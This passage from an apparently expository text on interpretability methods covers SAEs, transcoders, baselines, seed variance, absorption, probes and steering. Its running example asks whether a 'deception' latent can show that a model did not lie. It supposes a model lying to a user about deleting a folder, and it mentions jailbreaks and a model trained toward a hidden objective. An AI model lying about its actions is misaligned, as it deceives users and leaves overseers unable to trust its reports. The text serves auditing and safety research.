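Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained dictionaries normally on randomised Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals, and in another they did the same but kept the trained word vectors. They also used the published Pythia weights from before training began. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared.

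For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 random latents, then used each label to judge whether the tokens highlighted in a text were ones that activated the latent. Scores for the trained and randomised versions of the 6.9B model overlapped, and the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and randomised versions was clearer for the smallest models. Reconstruction scores were also broadly similar. The increase in loss when the dictionary replaces a model's activations is not useful for this comparison, because a random model predicts text very badly with or without the replacement.

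A model that has learned nothing can give readable latents because the text itself has structure. Suppose that an input is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of strengths and D holds the directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

Heap and colleagues show that multiplying by a single matrix changes the directions but keeps the sparse list the same. They also find signs of this effect in small random networks, which may increase the sparsity. They leave open which of these effects explains the results for full transformers.

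One latent from a randomised model responded to "Stark" in "Tony Stark" and in the names of a university town and a lighting company. Its label described people or things with authority over something. A reader who saw only the label might think the model had learned something about authority.

To separate such latents from more abstract ones, Heap and colleagues measured how widely a latent's activity is spread over different tokens:

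H = −Σ p_t ln p_t

Here p_t is the share of the latent's total strength that falls on token t in its top examples. A latent that fires on only one word has H = 0. The ten strongest tokens for the Gemma Scope 2 latent included "locked" four times, "time" twice, and four other words once each. If all ten strengths were equal, H would be about 1.6, the same as for a latent that responds equally to five words.

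H rose with depth in the trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts, and stayed lower in the randomised models. A high H alone doesn't show that a latent represents an abstract concept, because the control had the highest values and its labels were useless. Only the trained models had latents with both widely spread activity (a high H) and an accurate label. If latent 8,041 fires mostly on "lie", "fraud" and "deceive", a random network might have produced it too.

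An earlier version of the paper was called *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The new title is about the scores' shortcomings, which fits the evidence better. Heap and colleagues state that they do not claim SAEs capture nothing beyond what a random model contains. They tested only Pythia models, mostly with SAEs trained on 100 million tokens, although a few repeat runs with a billion tokens gave similar results.

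### Latents that depend on the random seed

SAE training starts from random weights set by a seed. If SAEs find directions that exist in the model, two runs with different seeds should find mostly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changing only the seed.

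A latent's number identifies it only within its own dictionary, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other to make the average cosine similarity as high as possible. They did this once with the decoder columns and once with the encoder rows. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times and a similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

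Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs that differed only in their random seed. For SAEs with about 32,000 latents on an MLP block of Pythia 160M, 42% of latents were shared across seeds. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30% were. The overlap fell with more latents or more active latents per token, and rose with longer training. Older ReLU SAEs with the L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose didn't test JumpReLU SAEs, the type in both Gemma Scope suites, so their figures don't apply directly to either suite.

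Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia 160M with different seeds and found that about 35% of latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same independent 58% chance of being unmatched in each comparison, only about 1% would remain unmatched after eight comparisons (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013). Some latents appear in nearly every run, and others appear in only one.

Latents found in only one run aren't necessarily noise. One was labeled "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations" with a label score of 0.87, but its closest partner in the other run responded to fragments of words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but shouldn't be treated as a complete list of the model's features. Even when a latent has no counterpart, the other dictionary may cover the same concept with several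 narrower latents.

In the deception example, a second dictionary might have no equivalent of latent 8,041, or might have a deception latent that the published dictionary lacks. A dishonest developer could exploit this variation. Suppose that in any one run there is a 30% chance that the latent labelled "deception" stays inactive throughout the safety test. A developer who trains five dictionaries independently has an 83% chance of getting at least one such result (1 − 0.7⁵) and could publish only that dictionary, with figures that are all true.

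Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so reviewers can't use that release to check whether latents recur across seeds. Same-numbered latents in neighbouring dictionaries of the same width may therefore have started from the same direction. They could still be related, but their resemblance wouldn't be independent evidence that the model uses that direction.

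The repeat runs in Gemma Scope 2 use different seeds, but they cover only one of the 12 combinations of width and sparsity available for the residual stream at the four layers where they were run. Reviewers can't directly check a claim about a latent in any of the other 11 against a second run. McDougall and colleagues don't report how many latents the repeat runs share or give a random baseline, but anyone can download the files and calculate the overlap.

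The suite also uses Matryoshka training, which Google DeepMind says helps SAEs find more useful concepts. McDougall and colleagues say it is an open question whether this training stops broad latents from splitting into narrower ones. In the synthetic experiment, it shifted recovery slightly towards moderately common directions but did not increase the total recovered. Reviewers can use the repeat runs to check whether it makes latents more stable between seeds.

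### Baselines and seeds to ask for

A score should be compared with a baseline from the same test. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* page gives a readability score of 0.83 for a Gemma Scope SAE, and the partly random soft-frozen dictionary scored 0.88 at the same layer, but these scores come from different tests and don't show that the Gemma Scope SAE is less readable. Neuronpedia scored each latent on 14 texts, ten of them random, while Korznikov and colleagues used equal numbers of texts that did and didn't activate the latent. If the score is the share of correct guesses and none of the random texts activate the latent, always guessing "inactive" would score 0.71 in Neuronpedia's test and 0.50 in the other.

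A reviewer should ask the developer for the following, with the same tests and settings as for the published scores:

| Request | What it can reveal | What a reviewer needs to do it alone |
|---|---|---|
| The three frozen designs, trained on the same text with the same settings | How much of each score depends on learned directions or learned activation patterns | Language model and similar training text |
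| A dictionary trained the same way on a model with random weights | Whether readable labels reflect only the words in the text | Language model and similar training text |
| At least three seeds of each dictionary | Whether a gap is larger than the noise, and whether a particular latent reappears | Language model and similar training text, or the files if the developer publishes them |
| The number of dictionaries trained and the reason for choosing this one | Whether the developer picked a convenient run | Only the developer knows |

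Training the published design and three frozen versions for one layer, with three seeds each, would take about six days on one Nvidia A100, since Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours per dictionary. The training text is a bigger problem. Google trained most Gemma Scope SAEs on eight billion private tokens, 16 times as many as in this experiment. If a reviewer's frozen dictionary scores as well as Google's after far less training, the published score is poor evidence of meaningful latents. If Google's scores better, the extra training might be the reason, and only Google can run a fair comparison because the text is private.

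To read a score, the reviewer can calculate how much of it the baseline also achieves:

share = (baseline score − floor) / (published score − floor)

The floor is the score of a method with no information. In the Gemma experiment, the floor for one-latent probing is 0.5, so the frozen decoder achieves (0.692 − 0.5) / (0.721 − 0.5) = 87% of the trained dictionary's advantage over chance. The floor for explained variance is 0, so the frozen decoder achieves 0.570 / 0.852 = 67% of the trained dictionary's score. Training the decoder therefore matters more for reconstruction than for this probing test. Korznikov and colleagues recommend reading each gap separately because an overall pass or fail would hide such differences.

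The share means little if the scores vary a lot between seeds. The trained dictionary's probing scores had a standard deviation of 0.026 over three runs, almost as large as its lead of 0.029 over the frozen decoder. Single-run scores of 0.72 and 0.69 therefore wouldn't show that the trained dictionary is better. Even a large and reliable gap would show only that training the dictionary helped, and wouldn't confirm the meaning of any particular latent.

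To check a claim about one latent, the reviewer should look for its counterpart in the other seeds by comparing both encoder rows and decoder columns. If latent 8,041 has a close match in each of three runs, and all the matches stay inactive on the same conversations, the result doesn't depend on one run. The latents could still all respond to the wrong thing. If there is no match, the reviewer should ask which latents in the other dictionaries respond to known lies and whether any of those latents activated in the safety test.

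All the experiments on real language models relied on open weights. Korznikov and colleagues read activations from Gemma and Llama, Heap and colleagues overwrote Pythia's weights with random numbers, and Paulo and Belrose trained their Pythia SAEs on the model's public training text. Outsiders can't do any of this with a closed model, but matching latents between seeds requires only the dictionary files. If the developer of a closed model published SAEs trained from three seeds, a reviewer could check whether a latent in one reappears in the other two, but couldn't run any of them on a conversation.

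## Testing what a latent is said to do

In the running example, the developer states that latent 8,041 tracks deception. If the chat model is open-weight and the developer has released the SAE, a reviewer can run both on new conversations, and a few dozen texts can be enough to refute that claim. An inactive latent can't support the broader conclusion that the model deceived nobody, because that conclusion is about the whole model.

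### Writing the test texts

The reviewer first has to decide what counts as deception. A workable definition is that the model tells the user something its own records contradict. In one positive text, a log shows the model deleted a folder, and the model then tells the user that it never touched the folder. The matching negative text ends with the same message, but the log shows no deletion. If the latent fires equally on both, it is responding to the wording of the denial.

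Where possible, the model itself should tell the lies. If it only reads a false message written by the reviewer, the latent may stay inactive because the model isn't lying. Set-ups like the hidden-identity game described earlier make models lie often enough for reviewers to collect examples.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of detecting and steering 500 concepts and included hard negatives. To make them, a language model listed ambiguous words related to each concept and wrote texts that use those words in another sense. A reviewer testing a deception label could include "lie down", honest mistakes and news reports about fraud. Lamsiyah and colleagues rate a label as weakly supported if it rests only on selected activating examples. They count correct predictions on unseen positive and negative texts as moderate evidence, and success on hard negatives and counterexamples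 as stronger evidence.

The two groups of texts also shouldn't differ systematically in anything but the property being tested. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a latent that separated human writing from ChatGPT's with an AUC of 0.82. AUC is the probability that a random positive text gets a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the latent fired mainly on punctuation, and in that dataset the AI texts were more likely to end with a period and the human texts with a space. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had the same problem when they compared harmful and harmless requests. One of their best latents seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions.

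### Counting hits and false alarms

An SAE gives a latent's activation strength on every token, but the reviewer needs one result per conversation. The simplest rule is to count the latent as firing if it is active on any token of the model's reply. Longer replies give it more chances to fire, so the groups should have replies of similar length.

The reviewer should also train a linear probe on the same activations. This is a classifier with one weight for each entry of the activation:

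score = w · x + b

The reviewer fits the probe's weights w and offset b to labelled examples from one batch of conversations, then tests the probe on another batch. SAE training, by contrast, uses no labels. All numbers in this table are invented.

| Type of text | Conversations | Latent 8,041 fires | Linear probe fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lies to the user | 100 | 24 | 81 |
| The same statements, but true | 100 | 15 | 9 |
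| Stories and news reports about fraud | 100 | 88 | 12 |
| Ordinary chats | 100 | 2 | 3 |

The latent fires on 24% of the lies and 15% of the true statements, a difference that could easily be chance. It fires on 88% of the texts about fraud, so "text about fraud" would be a better label. If the developer says "deception" only meant the topic, then the fact that the latent did not fire in the safety test has little bearing on whether the model lied.

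Ten lies can be enough for a refutation like this, because a latent that caught 90% of lies would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of missing eight or more of them. Confirming the claim takes far more work. Even if the latent had fired on all 100 lies, it could still miss about 3% of similar ones, since a latent with that miss rate would fire on all 100 about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The result would also apply only to the kinds of lie that the reviewer collected.

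False alarms matter more when lies are rare. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a lie, a false alarm rate of 2% gives about 20 false alarms for every lie, and the latent detects only a quarter of the lies. Wu and colleagues repeated their detection test with only about 1% of the texts positive, and the SAE latents again did badly.

Kantamneni and colleagues found that a Gemma Scope latent for "mentions of living rooms" identified English sentences containing the phrase with an AUC of 0.99, but the AUC fell to 0.64 when they translated the sentences into French. When they tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the latent was most active on the English version and completely inactive on the French. If the developer's safety test included French conversations, an English-only deception latent would not have activated in them, whatever the model did.

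Tests on new texts can also show that a latent is more useful than its label suggests. Another latent, described as "names of researchers and scientific authors", recognised places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989.

### Splitting and absorption

A latent can miss cases of a concept because the dictionary divides that concept among several latents. In feature splitting, a concept with one latent in a small dictionary, such as mathematics, has several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, such as algebra and geometry. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports a simple case in a Gemma Scope SAE for the 2B model, where one latent fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on those that start with a capital "L". A reviewer who tests only one of them for "starts with L" will record many misses.

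Splitting is fairly easy to detect. Chanin and colleagues train a classifier on the single best latent, then on the best two, and so on, and measure each classifier's F1 score, which is high only if it catches most positive cases and raises few false alarms. If adding a latent raises F1 by more than 0.03, they treat that latent as part of the split concept. A reviewer could run the same test on the lies in the table, and might find that latent 8,041 covers lies about money while three others cover the rest.

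Feature absorption is harder to notice. In another SAE for the same model, latent 6,510 seems to represent "starts with S" and has an F1 of 0.81. It fires on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", while latent 1,085 fires on "short" and its variants.

This happens because the training penalty rewards using fewer latents. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for "short". The activation for the word "short" is then s + t, and a dictionary can rebuild it in two ways:

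- One latent has the decoder column s and another has t. Both fire, so two latents are active.
- The "short" latent has the column s + t. It fires alone, and the "starts with S" latent learns to stay off for this word.

Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second uses one fewer latent, so its loss is lower. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model with four known directions. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one direction occurred only together with a broader one, the SAE absorbed the broader direction into the narrower one's latent.

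They also checked that the absorbed direction matters to the model itself. They trained a linear probe for "starts with S" and compared its direction with each latent's. Latent 1,085 lines up with the probe only about a fifth as well as latent 6,510, but it fires about five times as strongly on "short", so it adds a similar amount of the S direction. Switching off latent 1,085 had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. When they first removed the S direction from the latent, switching it off had no significant effect.

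Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some of their own for small Qwen and Llama models. It was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. They think their measure underestimates the problem, because it counts a case only if one latent has a much larger effect than the others and the main latents don't fire at all.

Lies about deleted folders are a subset of lies, so deception has the same kind of hierarchy as the spelling example. The dictionary could include the direction for deception in a latent for reports about file operations, and latent 8,041 would then be inactive on those lies. The dashboard for latent 8,041 would not show the gap.

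Google DeepMind used a version of Matryoshka training for Gemma Scope 2 partly because others had found that it reduces absorption. It recommends the residual stream SAEs with 262,000 latents and a medium L0 for finding latents connected to a behaviour, but says the narrower ones may also be useful. Absorption was worse in wider dictionaries in the earlier suite, so a reviewer should also run the test texts through at least one narrow SAE.

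### Switching the latent off and turning it up

A latent may fire on lies without having any influence on them. To check for an influence, the reviewer can change its strength while the model is running and see whether the replies change. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that leaves the rest of the activation alone:

x′ = x + (z′ − z) d

Adding (z′ − z)d to the activation changes a latent's strength from z to z′, where d is the latent's decoder column. Setting z′ to 0 switches the latent off. A cruder method replaces the activation with the edited reconstruction, which also discards everything the dictionary failed to reconstruct.

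The small dictionary from the beginning shows the difference. For the activation (3, 4), only its third latent was active, with a strength of 4 and the direction (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting that latent's contribution leaves (3, 4) − 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.6, 0.8). Replacing the activation with a reconstruction that omits the latent gives (0, 0). If the model then answers differently, the cause could be the loss of the remaining (0.6, 0.8), which was not part of the latent's contribution.

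Switching off an inactive latent does nothing, so the reviewer can use only the 24 conversations in which latent 8,041 fired on a lie. For each one, the model writes its reply 20 times with the latent on and 20 times with it off. If the model lies in about 70% of replies either way, the latent probably doesn't cause the lies. If the rate falls from 70% to 20%, the reviewer should repeat the test with another latent of similar strength, because any large edit might disturb the model enough to change its answers.

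The test can mislead whether or not the model's behavior changes. A model may have several mechanisms that produce the same lie, so it can continue to lie after the reviewer blocks one that it uses. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment in which an edit changed a model's answer through a mechanism that had been inactive before the edit, so the result didn't show how the model normally finds the answer.

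Steering does the opposite and sets the latent to a high value. If the latent represents lying, the model should lie more often, but if it represents the topic of deception, the model will probably start talking about fraud. High values also damage the model. McGrath and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B about the Andromeda Galaxy while increasing the strength of a latent for pirate speech. At a strength of 0.6 the model talked like a pirate and got most of the facts right, at 1 it got many wrong, and at 1.4 every factual claim was false. The language model that graded the answers still gave the last one a high score, because its instructions covered only coherence and pirate style. This is a serious problem when testing a deception latent, since false statements from a damaged model look like lies.

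The usual baseline for a latent is a difference-in-means steering vector. The reviewer averages the activations from texts that contain the concept, subtracts the average from texts that don't, and adds a multiple of the difference to the activation being steered. If the averages are (3, 4) and (3, 1), the direction is (0, 3), or (0, 1) after scaling to length one. To detect the concept, the reviewer takes the dot product of an activation with the scaled direction, so (2, 5) scores 5 and (2, 1) scores 1.

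Wu and colleagues compared ways to steer the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. A language model rated each steered reply from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. They combined the ratings with a harmonic mean, so one bad rating pulls the whole score down. The average scores were 0.894 for asking for the concept in the prompt, 0.615 for LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices, 0.239 for difference in means and 0.165 for Gemma Scope latents.

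The latents came with Neuronpedia's automatic labels, and a mislabelled latent will steer towards the wrong thing. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, therefore labelled them with the tags users gave their posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. They calculated the share of each post's tokens on which a latent fired, and matched latents to the tags that this share predicted best. In Gemma 2 9B IT, latents labelled with tags from several of the forums steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though prompting still did better.

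Jørgensen and Hansen had also filtered the latents by a measure of their effect on the model's output. Dropping this filter made little difference, so latents chosen only for when they fire still pushed the model towards the concept in their label. This is encouraging for a reviewer who mainly tests when latents fire. But the concepts were topics such as baseball, which users tag in large numbers. There are no such tags for a chatbot's lies, which are also much harder to recognise from their words.

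### Simple probes on the same activations

Wu and colleagues also tested detection on texts that a language model wrote to contain each concept. The table gives the mean AUC over four layers, two in each model.

| Method | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| A language model that judges the text | 0.929 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 |
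| Word counts | 0.914 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 |

The gap between the two SAE rows shows that much of the problem comes from the labels. With 144 labelled examples per concept, Wu and colleagues could usually find a latent that worked much better than the one whose label matched the concept. A developer who picks a latent because its Neuronpedia label is "deception" is using the method that scored lowest in the table.

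A classifier that used only word counts, without access to the model's activations, scored 0.914, so most of the concepts were easy to recognise from vocabulary. This limits what the benchmark can show. Recognising the lie about the folder requires comparing the reply with the log, and word counts would not help with that.

Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers on the latents of Gemma Scope and, as a check, Llama Scope, and compared them with five ordinary methods on the raw activations. They used 113 existing yes-or-no datasets, on subjects from grammar to the sport an athlete plays. The classifiers on latents did best on only 2.2% of the datasets. They had expected these classifiers to help most when labelled examples were few, unbalanced or partly wrong, or when the test texts differed from the training texts, but they found no consistent advantage in any of these conditions.

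Kantamneni and colleagues found that an SAE classifier using each latent's highest strength anywhere in the text beat ordinary probes on 19.6% of datasets, but those probes saw only the last token. When the researchers added an ordinary probe that also reads the whole text, the figure dropped to 8.7%. *Takeaways*, a forum post from the same project, describes a pattern in which promising SAE results disappeared whenever the researchers looked hard for a strong baseline.

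Smith and colleagues ran a test closer to a safety audit. They tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests to Gemma 2 9B IT, even when the user disguised the request with a jailbreak, which is text meant to get around the model's refusals. They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that didn't appear in training. Some harmless prompts looked dangerous, for example because they asked the model to put a harmful request into capital letters.

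The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training prompts and about 0.999 on the new ones. The best single latent couldn't fit even the training prompts. Classifiers on about 20 latents fitted them and also worked on held-out prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, thinking that a few meaningful latents would be less likely than a full probe to rely on accidental patterns.

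Smith and colleagues suspected that the original Gemma Scope chat SAEs were at a disadvantage because Lieberum and colleagues hadn't trained them on real conversations. Further training on the model's own replies closed about half the gap. Smith and colleagues also cite a parallel experiment on detecting deceptive behaviour by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Linear probes beat SAE probes in that experiment too, which is the most direct evidence against relying on latent 8,041.

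After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave fundamental research on SAEs lower priority. Smith and colleagues also cite other groups' disappointing results on steering and on removing knowledge from models, and known defects such as absorption and missing concepts. They argue that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks on which they beat simple methods. They speculate that the field has invested too much in SAEs, but still expect them to be useful for investigating unexplained behaviour.

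Sam Marks, who works on interpretability, disputed the conclusion in a discussion of the post, arguing that even a perfect dictionary, with a clear latent for every concept in the model, might not help a classifier generalise better than a linear probe. If so, the experiment would show little about how well SAEs decompose activations. One member of the DeepMind team replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but a large one suggests that the SAEs didn't find the right concepts.

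The dispute matters less to a reviewer than to the researchers, because the developer used a single latent as a detector and these experiments test that use. Even if Marks's objection is a good defense of the dictionary, it doesn't show that latent 8,041 is a good detector.

### What a silent latent leaves open

A probe can also show that the model's activations contain information that the latent misses. In the invented table, the probe caught 81 lies and the latent 24 from the same activations, so those activations contained at least some information that separates lying from telling the truth.

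Some information may not reach any latent, so even a reviewer who checks all of them would miss it. Smith and colleagues trained one probe on the real activations and another on Gemma Scope's reconstructions. The probes' scores differed by less than 0.001 on the training prompts, but on new jailbreaks the reconstruction probe scored 0.048 lower. The reconstruction error therefore contained information about harmful intent that mattered most in unfamiliar cases.

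If no deception latent fires when a model lies, the model may still represent deception. A second dictionary trained from another random seed may contain a latent that the first one lacks, absorption can hide a concept behind a narrower latent, and the model may represent the lie at a layer that the SAE doesn't read. A failed probe wouldn't rule out a representation of deception either, because the probe could be reading the wrong layer, or the model could represent the concept in a way that no single direction captures.

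The developer could make a weaker claim that a reviewer can check. Suppose that the latent catches a share h of lies like those in the safety test, and that each lie has the same independent chance of being caught. If the test contained m lies, the probability that the latent missed all of them is

(1 − h)^m

With a hit rate of h = 0.9, the latent would miss both of two lies only 1% of the time, so its silence would be decent evidence that the model told at most one. With h = 0.24, as in the table, it would miss all of ten lies 6% of the time, so its silence is weak evidence. A developer who reports that a latent stayed silent should therefore also publish its hit rate, which the reviewer can measure again on new lies. The calculation still assumes that the lies in the safety test resemble the ones used to measure h, and nobody can be sure that they do.

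### Finding things nobody was looking for

The comparisons above all start with a known concept and labelled examples. In *Position* (2026), Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts but are especially good at discovering unknown ones. They think this distinction separates the negative results from the positive ones.

The question-mark latent revealed a difference in formatting between the two datasets that Smith and colleagues weren't looking for. They doubt that they would have noticed it with linear probes alone. They then made the formatting more alike, which probably also helped the linear probe in the later comparison.

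Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE latent to find labeling errors in a public dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The latent seemed to respond to bad grammar but often didn't match the dataset's labels, and many of the mismatched sentences really were ungrammatical. They asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority judgment differed from the label for 25% of them. However, a linear classifier trained on the faulty labels led them to the same errors, so they didn't need the SAE to find them.

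In a 2025 auditing game, teams examined a model that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Marks, one of the researchers behind the game, counts it among the tasks on which SAE-based methods at first seemed to be the best available. Semantic search, a simple method that finds texts by meaning instead of exact words, later turned out to be a good alternative. Marks concluded that understanding a model's training data without interpretability tools is easier than the researchers had realised.

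Semantic search requires the training data, which developers of open-weight models often keep private. A reviewer who has only the weights and a dictionary can still run conversations through the model and look for latents that fire unexpectedly. For Gemma 3 27B, the reviewer can start with the Neuronpedia demonstration mentioned earlier. Any suspicious latent found this way would need the same tests as latent 8,041.

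Marks sees another use for latents when a developer knows that a model relies on an unwanted cue but has no labelled data that separates the cue from the legitimate signal, so a linear probe is no help. In one experiment, he and his colleagues reduced a classifier's reliance on gender when it guessed people's professions. A person read the latents and removed those related to gender, without needing texts labelled by gender. He acknowledges that deleting gendered words later worked well on the same task, so the task was easier than he had thought. He still expects the approach to matter for a distinction such as whether a model tells people what it believes or what they want to hear, because it is hard to collect examples that separate the two.

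## What a released transcoder adds

The checks so far concern one latent at a time, but a developer may also claim that one latent drives another. Suppose the developer in the running example also publishes transcoders for every layer. In its safety report, it claims that when the model lies about a deleted folder, latent 512 at layer 12, labelled "deleted files", feeds latent 2,077 at layer 20, which promotes words of denial. With the transcoders, a reviewer can calculate how strongly the first latent feeds the second and then test the result in the real model.

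### The weight between two latents

SAEs don't allow this calculation because an MLP block is nonlinear. With an SAE on each side of the block, the effect of a latent before it on a latent after it depends on the rest of the activation. A transcoder latent's encoder reads the block's input and its decoder contributes to the block's output, so the direct path from one transcoder latent to one in a later layer on the same token contains only additions.

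Let latent i at layer 12 have strength z_i and decoder column d_i. It adds z_i d_i to the residual stream. At layer 20 the stream is

r = z_i d_i + u

where u is everything else. Latent j at layer 20 has encoder row e_j and offset b_j, so its value before the threshold is

h_j = e_j · r + b_j = z_i (e_j · d_i) + e_j · u + b_j

The direct effect of latent i is its strength times a fixed weight:

w_ij = e_j · d_i

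In the folder example, the log and the denial are on different tokens, so the link has to go through attention. If an attention head gives the log token an attention weight a (the share of its total attention that goes to that token) and transforms what it copies with a matrix M, the contribution to latent j is z_i a (e_j · M d_i). The weight a depends on the text, but McDougall and colleagues point out that the connection becomes linear once the attention patterns are frozen at the values the model produced on that text.

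The small transcoder from the beginning can serve as an example. Its third latent had a strength of 4 and the decoder column (−0.3, 0.4). Suppose a later latent on the same token has the encoder row (1, 2), no offset and a threshold of 3. The weight is 1 × (−0.3) + 2 × 0.4 = 0.5, so the earlier latent contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2. The effect of switching it off depends on what the rest of the stream contributes:

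| Contribution from the rest | Later latent's strength, earlier latent on | Later latent's strength, earlier latent off | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 (2.5 is below the threshold) | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 0 (1.5 is below the threshold) | −3.5 |
| 5 | 7 | 5 | −2 |

The weight is 0.5 in every row, but only the last row shows the change that it predicts.

The weight also doesn't show whether the two latents ever fire on the same text. Two dictionaries of 262,144 latents each form about 69 billion pairs, and a list of the largest weights will include pairs that never fire together.

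The example also ignores the normalisation step before the MLP block. This step divides the stream by its overall size s and multiplies each entry by a learned weight, so the contribution is z_i e_j · (g ⊙ d_i) / s, where g holds the learned weights and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. g is fixed, but s changes from token to token. If s is 2 and the learned weights are all 1, the contribution in the example falls from 2 to 1.

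Freezing attention hides any effect a latent has on where the model attends. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* describes such an effect in Qwen-3 models completing rhyming couplets. Some latents fire near the end of the second line and make the model attend back to the end of the first, where other latents represent the sound to rhyme with. With frozen attention, a reviewer can trace how the sound reaches the second line but not why the model attended to the end of the first.

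### Skip and cross-layer transcoders

The skip transcoders in Gemma Scope 2 change this calculation. Their skip connection, the linear term W_skip x, also carries the output of earlier latents through the block. If one layer lies between latents i and j, the weight becomes

w_ij = e_j · d_i + e_j · (W_skip d_i)

If the skip matrix in the example turns (−0.3, 0.4) into (−0.4, 0), the second term is −0.4 and the total weight falls from 0.5 to 0.1. A reviewer who used only the decoder and encoder would overestimate the link fivefold. There are seven such blocks between layers 12 and 20. The signal can pass through or around each skip matrix, which gives 128 routes, but multiplying the matrices together covers them all.

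McDougall and colleagues found that skip connections lower FVU at a given L0 for both ordinary and cross-layer transcoders. They credit the extra parameters and the linear computation that the skip matrix takes over from the latents. The linear computation is probably the larger factor in wide dictionaries, where the skip matrix adds relatively few parameters. In Gemma 3 27B, an activation has 5,376 entries, so the skip matrix has about 29 million weights, only 1% as many as the encoder and decoder of a transcoder with 262,144 latents. But the skip matrix can't be read as a list of concepts, so part of the improvement in FVU comes from a component that can't be labelled.

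The latents of a cross-layer transcoder write to later layers too, through a separate decoder column for each, so the prediction for layer ℓ adds up contributions from all layers so far:

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} W_dec^{k→ℓ} f_k + b_ℓ

In a cross-layer transcoder, the direct weight from latent i in layer k to a later latent j is the sum of e_j · d_i^{k→m} over every layer m from k up to the one before latent j's. When the model builds up a concept over several layers, one latent can represent the whole sequence without needing a near-copy at each layer. Researchers combine these weights into circuit-tracing graphs, which trace an answer back to the words of the prompt. McDougall and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders and skip connections both make these graphs smaller.

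### Replacing the MLP block

A transcoder approximates an MLP block's computation, so the natural test is to replace the block's output with the transcoder's prediction and measure how much the model's loss increases.

The loss increase from substituting the transcoder isn't enough on its own, because removing a single block may barely affect the model. The reviewer should also replace the block's output with zeros and, for a skip transcoder, run the skip connection with all latents switched off. Suppose zeros raise the loss by 0.40, the skip connection and constant offset alone raise it by 0.15, and the full transcoder raises it by 0.05. The transcoder recovers 0.35 of the 0.40, but the latents account for only 0.10 of that. This split is rough, because the skip matrix and latents were trained together, and a skip matrix trained alone might do better.

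Another useful test is to replace all the blocks at once. Each transcoder then receives input distorted by the others, which it was not trained on, so small increases in loss at single layers can add up to a large one. Developers who explain a behaviour with links across 20 layers are relying on all those transcoders together.

The MLP block's own neurons are another baseline. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only the few dozen most active neurons for each token and trained a linear map to correct their combined output. They measured KL divergence, which compares the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens before and after the replacement. Across several models, the corrected neurons changed the predictions less than the transcoders did, despite having much higher FVU. Part of this advantage probably comes from training the linear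 map to reduce KL divergence directly, which most published transcoders were not trained to do. Without the map, the neurons did badly on both measures in Gemma 3 4B.

Shabalin and Piotrowski note that the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders for Gemma 3 predict the block's output after the normalisation step that follows the block. A reviewer who replaces the block's output with this prediction needs to insert it after that step, or the model will normalise it a second time.

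### Testing a predicted link in the real model

Even if the transcoders pass the replacement test, a link between two latents may not exist in the model. To test the claim about latents 512 and 2,077, the reviewer can do the following:

1. Collect conversations in which both latents fire, such as new lies about deleted folders.
2. Run the real model, with its own MLP blocks, and use the transcoders only to read the strengths of the two latents.
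3. Subtract z_i d_i from the residual stream wherever latent 512 fires, and let the rest of the model run normally.
4. Record the new strength of latent 2,077 and the new output of the real MLP block at layer 20.
5. Repeat with another latent of similar strength in place of latent 512.

The reviewer can first run step 3 with the attention patterns, the normalisation sizes and the outputs of the blocks in between frozen. The input to latent 2,077 must then fall by exactly the predicted amount, because this follows from the arithmetic. A mismatch therefore means that the reviewer has loaded something wrongly, but the test gives no evidence about the model.

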